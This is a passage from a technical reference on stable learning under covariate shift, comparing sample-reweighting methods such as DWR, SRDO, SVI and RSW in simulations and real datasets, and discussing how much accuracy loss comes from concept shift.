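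| Gates without weights | 0.498 | 0.133 | 0.694 | 0.471 | 0.116 | 0.635 |
| DWR | 0.586 | 0.043 | 0.676 | 0.421 | 0.027 | 0.475 |
| SRDO | 0.601 | 0.040 | 0.698 | 0.433 | 0.035 | 0.499 |
| SVI, one round | 0.374 | 0.023 | 0.413 | 0.380 | 0.038 | 0.445 |
| SVI | 0.356 | 0.020 | 0.415 | 0.357 | 0.013 | 0.380 |

With 1,000 samples, DWR and SRDO halve the spread of ordinary regression's error across environments but raise the mean error by more than a third. Their stability is of no use here, because ordinary regression's error in its worst environment (0.572) is lower than either method's average error.

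With 2,000 samples, the three mean errors are about equal, and decorrelation has a real advantage in the worst environment. The change is abrupt, since at 1,500 samples DWR's mean error is still 0.565, compared with 0.411 for ordinary regression.

Stronger bias hurts ordinary regression but not SVI. At 1,500 samples, raising the training rate from 2 to 3 increased the mean error of ordinary regression from 0.374 to 0.443, while SVI's fell from 0.345 to 0.330.

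### Why decorrelation raised the mean error

If the test environments are balanced, V does not improve predictions on average, so no longer using it as a proxy cannot be the main reason for the higher mean error. Most of the additional error must then come from poor coefficients on the stable variables or from coefficients on V that the weights did not remove.

Uneven weights are one cause. With DWR, the effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of n in the smaller samples, so 1,000 samples could carry only about as much information as 100 equally weighted ones. Most of this loss is unnecessary, because removing V does not require breaking the correlations among the stable variables. SRDO's target is even more demanding, because the weights that make two Gaussian covariates exactly independent have an infinite mean square when the correlation is 0.5 or more. DWR also left clearly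 nonzero coefficients on the unstable variables, especially in small samples, and SVI sometimes reduced these by a factor of 10 to 100.

Misspecification is another cause, and more data would not remove it. The outcome contains the product S₁S₂S₃. When the stable variables are Gaussian with correlations of 0.9, the best linear fit captures part of this product by adding 0.9 to the slopes of S₁, S₂ and S₃. Under exact independence weights with zero means, the product adds nothing to any slope. The weighted regression then recovers the linear coefficients in the formula for Y but predicts worse in test environments where the stable variables are still correlated.

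In the starting population, the mean squared error beyond the noise is 4.89 for the best linear fit in S and 11.69 for the fit with exact independence weights. Neither fit uses V. The difference is smaller after selection, which favours samples with f(S) near zero. A rough calculation for a bias rate of 2.5, treating the five stable variables as identical, gives root-mean-square errors of about 0.33 for the first fit and 0.40 for the second, noise included. At 2,000 samples, the errors in the table are 0.357 for SVI, 0.421 for DWR and 0.433 for SRDO. These values are consistent with this explanation, although DWR removes only covariances and the tests include other bias rates.

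Fitting a new model after selection avoids both problems. A single round of SVI starts from the same kind of weights as DWR, but its mean error at 1,000 samples is 0.374, compared with 0.586 for DWR. Further rounds reduce it only to 0.356. Without the weights, the gates did worse than ordinary regression, so they need the weights too.

### Larger samples and nonlinear outcomes

In the nonlinear experiments of the SVI paper, the outcome is the output of a random network. With a training rate of 2.0, a plain network had mean errors of 0.221 at 15,000 samples, 0.262 at 20,000 and 0.249 at 25,000. A network trained with SRDO's weights had mean errors of 0.244, 0.288 and 0.231. At the two smaller sizes, its errors had a larger spread as well as a higher mean than the plain network's.

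The gain in stability was clearer under strong bias. With 25,000 samples and a bias rate of 2.2, SRDO reduced the spread from 0.312 to 0.203 and the mean error from 0.498 to 0.469. In the same setting, the nonlinear version of SVI, which uses SRDO's weights only for selection, had a mean error of 0.126 and a spread of 0.002. Gates without weights reached 0.208, so selection helped in the nonlinear case even without reweighting.

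Small differences in these results mean little. The plain network's error rose when the sample grew from 15,000 to 20,000, though more data should not increase error. SRDO's mean error for 25,000 samples and a rate of 2.0 also appears twice in the paper, as 0.231 in one table entry and 0.236 in another.

In the SVI paper, direct weighted prediction had no consistent advantage in average accuracy, even with 25,000 samples. At a training rate of 1.8, SRDO had a mean error of 0.200 and a spread of 0.071, compared with 0.188 and 0.051 for the plain network.

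The validation procedure may also worsen the reweighting methods' results. The SVI experiments tune settings such as penalty strengths on data with the same bias rate as the training data, where relying on V improves the score. An analyst with data from only one environment would face the same problem.

### Random weights as artificial environments

*Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) proposes RSW, a method whose weights do not have to make the covariates independent. RSW draws many random weighting functions of X, treats each weighted dataset as a separate environment, and penalizes predictors whose best parameters change from one environment to another.

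Their theorem concerns a linear regression with one stable and one unstable variable, both standardized, and an omitted curve g(S). It assumes that the random weights leave the variances and covariance of S and V unchanged, and that the mean of S·g(S) varies less across weightings than the mean of V·g(S). The coefficient of S then varies less than that of V. The proof is short, because the difference between the variances of the two coefficients is

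(Var[E_w(S·g)] − Var[E_w(V·g)]) / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between S and V. The second assumption is therefore equivalent to the conclusion, and the real question is whether it holds.

It does hold in the three-value example, where positive weights that preserve the means, variances and covariance of S and V can move V's coefficient anywhere between −0.56 and 0.83 while the coefficient of S stays at 2. Penalizing this variation would identify V as unstable without independence weights.

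He and colleagues compared RSW with DWR, SRDO and other methods in simulations with ten covariates. Their stable variables are as weakly correlated as those in Xu and colleagues' simulations, but V depends on S even before any bias is added, so the mirror-image argument does not apply. The table gives mean squared errors over ten test environments, using the version of RSW with the penalty from invariant risk minimization.

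| Method | Mean, r = 2 | Spread | Worst | Mean, r = 3 | Spread | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.577 | 0.442 | 1.153 | 0.712 | 0.560 | 1.339 |
| DWR | 0.517 | 0.330 | 0.920 | 0.637 | 0.464 | 1.160 |
| SRDO | 0.594 | 0.459 | 1.193 | 0.704 | 0.552 | 1.325 |
| EIIL | 0.476 | 0.084 | 0.644 | 0.515 | 0.098 | 0.783 |
| RSW | 0.423 | 0.075 | 0.591 | 0.467 | 0.093 | 0.681 |

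Here DWR lowers both the mean error and the spread, as expected if strong correlations among the stable variables caused much of its trouble in the SVI experiments. But its errors still vary far more between environments than those of RSW or EIIL, which infers environments from the data. When He and colleagues strengthened the nonlinear part of the outcome, DWR again had a lower mean error and a smaller spread than ordinary training.

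More covariates made the results less consistent. With 20 covariates, DWR had a higher mean error than ordinary training (0.591 compared with 0.546), but with 30 its error was slightly lower (0.557 compared with 0.588). SRDO's mean error was within 0.001 of ordinary training in both cases. Its learned weights were probably too even to change the fit. If so, its failure is stronger evidence about how well the weights were estimated than about what exact independence weights would achieve.

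## Evidence from real datasets

Stable learning researchers have tested whether decorrelation improves predictions in new environments, using data on house prices, incomes, census records and images. None of the tests described here checks whether the distribution of Y given X stays fixed in those environments, as the theorems require. Calculations without a named source are this reference's own.

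### House prices and incomes

*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) reports two tests of its method, SVI, on real data. In the first, models predict house prices in King County, in the United States, from features such as the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. The models are trained on houses built between 1900 and 1919 and tested on houses built in five later periods of about two decades each. SVI had a lower error than the other methods in four of the five periods, and the gap was larger for newer houses.

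The second test uses the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. White women make up the training data, and the nine other combinations of race and sex are the test groups. On the four other groups of women, the methods performed about equally well. On the five groups of men, every method did worse, but SVI's performance dropped the least. The paper presents both sets of results as charts, without tables of errors.

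The choice of environments makes it doubtful that Y given X stayed fixed. The paper removes three columns from the housing data but names only the zip code, so the year of construction may or may not be a covariate. If it is, its training values, 1900 to 1919, never occur in the test data, so training and test do not have the same support. If it isn't, the distribution of Y given X stays fixed only if houses from 1910 and 1990 with the same recorded features have the same distribution of prices. The income test has the same problem with sex and race.

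The baselines in the SVI paper include the same selection procedure without weights, which suggests that the weights contributed to the improvement. But weights can help for reasons unrelated to the theorem. Independence weights emphasize rare combinations of covariates. If combinations that are rare among old houses are common among newer ones, the weights happen to make the training data more like the test data.

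### Averaged weights and census data

Yu and colleagues repeated both tests in 2025 and added five yes-or-no outcomes from US census data: employment, income, mobility, public health insurance and travel time. They trained once on Alabama and once on South Carolina, each time testing on the other 49 states. Averaging several sets of weights improved every reweighting method on all five outcomes. It also helped in most of the housing comparisons, and the gain in the income test was large for the five groups of men.

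These statements compare a reweighting method with and without averaging. They do not show that reweighting beats ordinary training, because averaging also makes the weights more even. The mean square of the averaged weights cannot exceed the average mean square of the separate sets. If the original weights were too uneven, making them more even would reduce the error even where decorrelation increased it.

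Yu and colleagues' own simulations contain such a case. With 1,000 samples and strongly correlated stable variables, averaging reduced DWR's mean error from 0.600 to 0.507, but ordinary regression had a lower error of 0.393.

### Coloured digits

Yu and colleagues also used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label. Digits 0 to 4 have the label 0, and digits 5 to 9 have the label 1. Each image has a colour, also coded 0 or 1, that differs from the label with probability R. They also flipped the label itself with probability 0.25 to add noise. R was 0.25 in training and 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 at test. Averaging the weights reduced the error here too.

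This is covariate shift if the colour follows the original label, before the noise is added. The colour then carries no information about the noise, and the label depends only on the digit's shape. If the colour instead follows the noisy label, it carries information about the noise, so changing R changes the distribution of Y given X and the shift is no longer covariate shift. The table shows the probability that the final label is 1 for a digit from 5 to 9.

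| Colour follows | Colour of the image | Training (R = 0.25) | Test (R = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Original label | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Noisy label | 1 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Noisy label | 0 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The paper doesn't make clear whether the colour follows the original label or the noisy one. It describes the colouring before the label noise, which suggests the original label. But it also presents the test as following the paper that introduced invariant risk minimization, and in the similar test by Lin and colleagues, colour is an effect of the label. Counting how often the colour matches the noisy label in the training images would settle the question, because the share is 62.5 per cent if the colour follows the original label and 75 per cent if it follows the noisy one.

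If the colour follows the noisy label, the test lies outside the theorem. The training data would not even favour shape over colour. With equally large classes, each matches the label in 75 per cent of images, and exchanging the two leaves the joint distribution unchanged. If an algorithm received shape and colour as two clean variables, regression with exact independence weights would give

predicted Y = 0.1 + 0.4 · shape + 0.4 · colour.

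Any preference for shape would have to come from the way the model learns from images.

If the colour follows the original label, the theorem's covariate shift assumption holds, but a regression on shape and colour themselves would not need weights. The mean of Y is exactly linear in shape, so colour gets a coefficient of zero without them. Weights could help only because a model trained on images recognizes shapes imperfectly, which makes colour a useful proxy for the shape information it misses.

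### Measuring how much of a loss comes from concept shift

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), again including Peng Cui, address the second question in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They studied five datasets: three from the US census, on income, mobility and public health insurance, one on traffic accidents and one on taxi rides. Most of their comparisons train a model in one state or city and test it in another.

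To attribute the loss of accuracy, they use a method called DISDE, which Cai and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs outcome data from the test environment and works as follows:

1. Define a shared distribution of X whose density is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the densities in training and test. It is high only where both are high.
2. Measure the model's error on this shared distribution twice, first with outcomes that follow the training relation between Y and X and then with outcomes that follow the test relation. The difference is the part due to Y given X.
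3. Attribute the rest of the change to X. It arises in moving from the training distribution to the shared one, and from the shared one to the test distribution.

In practice, a classifier supplies the weights that turn either set of samples into the shared distribution, much as in SRDO.

Two earlier examples show how DISDE separates error due to a change in X from error due to a change in Y given X. In the three-value example, the shared distribution gives all six combinations of S and V equal probability. The error of the regression with V rises from 0.148 in training to 0.302 on the shared distribution and 0.457 at test. The relation between Y and X does not change, so DISDE attributes the whole increase to X. In the confounder example, reorganizing the wards does not change the distribution of X, so DISDE attributes the whole increase in error, from 0.36 to 2.92, to Y given X. The reweighting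 theorems help only with the part due to X.

Liu and colleagues applied DISDE to XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The table gives their results for seven settings, which they chose to cover a wide range.

| Outcome | Training and test data | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to Y given X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
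| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mobility | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York State, 2010 and 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Younger and older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last setting artificially by changing the proportions of younger and older people in the data, because they found no natural shift between places that came mainly from X. Among the natural settings, only the change over time came mainly from X.

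### How common concept shift is

Liu and colleagues also give overall figures for pairs of environments in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In their introduction, they say that 80 per cent of these pairs suffer mainly from a change in Y given X. Later they report that this change accounts for more than half of the loss in 87.2 per cent of the pairs, and for more than 60 per cent of the loss in 70.2 per cent of them. They do not explain the difference between 80 and 87.2 per cent.

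They give the number of such pairs as 169, but this appears to be the total number of pairs they examined. The six natural settings have 50, 50, 50, 13, 3 and 3 possible test environments, which add up to 169. Accuracy also fell by only 6.4 points in one pair in the table. The percentages therefore probably describe a smaller set of pairs.

Two features of the design raise the share due to shifts in Y given X. First, the percentages cover only pairs with large losses, and a flexible model loses little from a mild shift in X. Second, the design uses XGBoost, and a linear model, which is more misspecified, would probably lose more from the same shift in X. The percentages show that violations of the theorems' assumption are common when a good standard model fails badly, but they don't measure the share of all shifts in tabular data that violate it. They come from the 2023 conference version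 of the paper, which Liu and colleagues revised in August 2025.

Liu and colleagues think missing variables are the likely cause, and one of their experiments supports this. Between California and Puerto Rico, they found that the relation between income and the covariates differed most for educated people in fields such as business, law and education. They suspected that language mattered, so they added a variable for English proficiency, and the loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points. The same variable brought no significant improvement when the test state was South Dakota, so which variables a dataset needs depends on where the analyst will use the model.

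These findings affect how to read the census tests by Yu and colleagues, because three of their five outcomes match those of Liu and colleagues and come from the same survey. Neither Alabama nor South Carolina is a training state in the table above, but the distribution of Y given X probably still differs among the 49 test states. If it does, the theorem cannot explain the gains from averaging.

The evidence on the Adult dataset is more favourable. Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost on white men and tested it on non-white women. Its error was slightly higher than that of the best model for the test group, and they conclude that the relation between Y and X largely carries over. However, they counted only wrong classifications. If the probability of a high income rose from 0.1 to 0.4 for everyone, the best guess would still be a low income, and the comparison would not detect the change. The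 SVI paper also tests a different shift, from white women to men.

Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, including DWR, which appears to be the decorrelation method of Kuang and colleagues. They combined DWR with XGBoost and grouped it with methods for imbalanced data. As a group, these methods did not clearly improve on XGBoost alone, and tuning them on data from the test environment helped little. This is weak evidence against the theory, since DWR removes only linear correlation and XGBoost has little misspecification for the weights to correct. But it suggests that an analyst who already uses a strong tree-based model would gain little from adding these weights.

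### Causal features compared with all features

A related idea is that a model should generalize better if it uses only causes of the outcome. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of them come from the 15 tasks introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Each task has data from several domains, such as regions or population groups.

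Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research and a doctor's advice. They classed features as causal if they almost certainly influence the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. The arguably causal set adds features that plausibly influence the outcome, even if the outcome may also influence them. Anti-causal features are effects of the outcome. Four of the 25 features in the diabetes data are causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The 17 arguably causal features include these four, along with others such as obesity, diet and exercise. High blood pressure and high cholesterol are among the six anti-causal features.

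In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate in both familiar and new domains, up to the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came second, and models with only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

The smaller feature sets also didn't make accuracy more stable. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less in new domains with all features than with causal features. The causal features had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model always predicted the most common label. In 15 tasks, the drops with all features and with the arguably causal features were indistinguishable.

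More surprisingly, adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them. On their own, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant in familiar domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new ones. Their relationship with the outcome evidently did not change enough to make adding them harmful.

### Why the smaller sets did worse

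This study does not test the minimal stable variable set, which can also include effects of the outcome and proxies for unmeasured causes, so a hand-picked set of causes can leave out many of the variables in it. For example, in the task of predicting length of stay in intensive care, Nastl and Hardt classify only 5 of 7,491 features as causal. If the other features contain information about the outcome that these five lack, the causal set is unstable in Xu and colleagues' sense, and their theory predicts that it will do worse.

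The success of the full set is also consistent with their theory, in which a sufficiently flexible learner needs no selection under covariate shift. Nastl and Hardt suggest nearly the same explanation. If all domains are positive reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one domain is also the best in every other, and methods such as boosted trees often come close to it.

However, their results could also occur without covariate shift. A feature whose relation to the outcome changes can still be worth keeping if the change is moderate, as in the confounder example. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in new domains only when the shift was strong. The study therefore cannot distinguish between three explanations: missing variables, moderate concept shift, and a flexible learner that did not need selection.

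Nastl and Hardt also tested more directly whether any selection would help. For each task, they drew 500 random subsets of the features and looked for one that did significantly better than the full set in new domains. They found such subsets only in a task about whether students answer a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill that the question tests, even though it is almost certainly a cause of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt have no explanation for this.

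The check rules out less when there are more features. The task on lead in children's blood has seven features and so 128 subsets, and 500 draws can cover nearly all of them. The diabetes task has 25 features and more than 33 million subsets. If ten of the features formed the minimal stable variable set and each feature entered a subset with probability one half, only one subset in 1,024 would contain all ten. The chance that none of the 500 draws contained all ten would be 61 per cent.

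Nastl and Hardt also tested five methods that learn from several domains, including invariant risk minimization, on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None did better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. They did not test DWR, SRDO or any other method that decorrelates covariates, so their study gives no direct evidence about reweighting.

### Data on which the theorems could be tested

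A test of the theorems on real data would need a shift that leaves the distribution of Y given X nearly fixed, and a model simple enough to be misspecified. Liu and colleagues' benchmark includes two candidate shifts: the change in health insurance between 2010 and 2017, and the artificial shift between younger and older Californians. A researcher could fit a linear model to each with and without independence weights. The comparison should include a flexible model on all the covariates, because an analyst could use that instead. The researcher would also have to rerun DISDE with the linear model to confirm the type of shift, since the published shares apply to XGBoost.

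Nastl and Hardt name two more tasks where earlier research suggests that causal prediction helps: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system. For both, one would first have to check whether the shift affects only X.

Later work continues to examine confounding and causal invariance. *When Shift Happens: Confounding Is to Blame* (2025) cites Liu and colleagues. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) cites Nastl and Hardt and concerns limited samples, where most of the difficulties with reweighting also arise.
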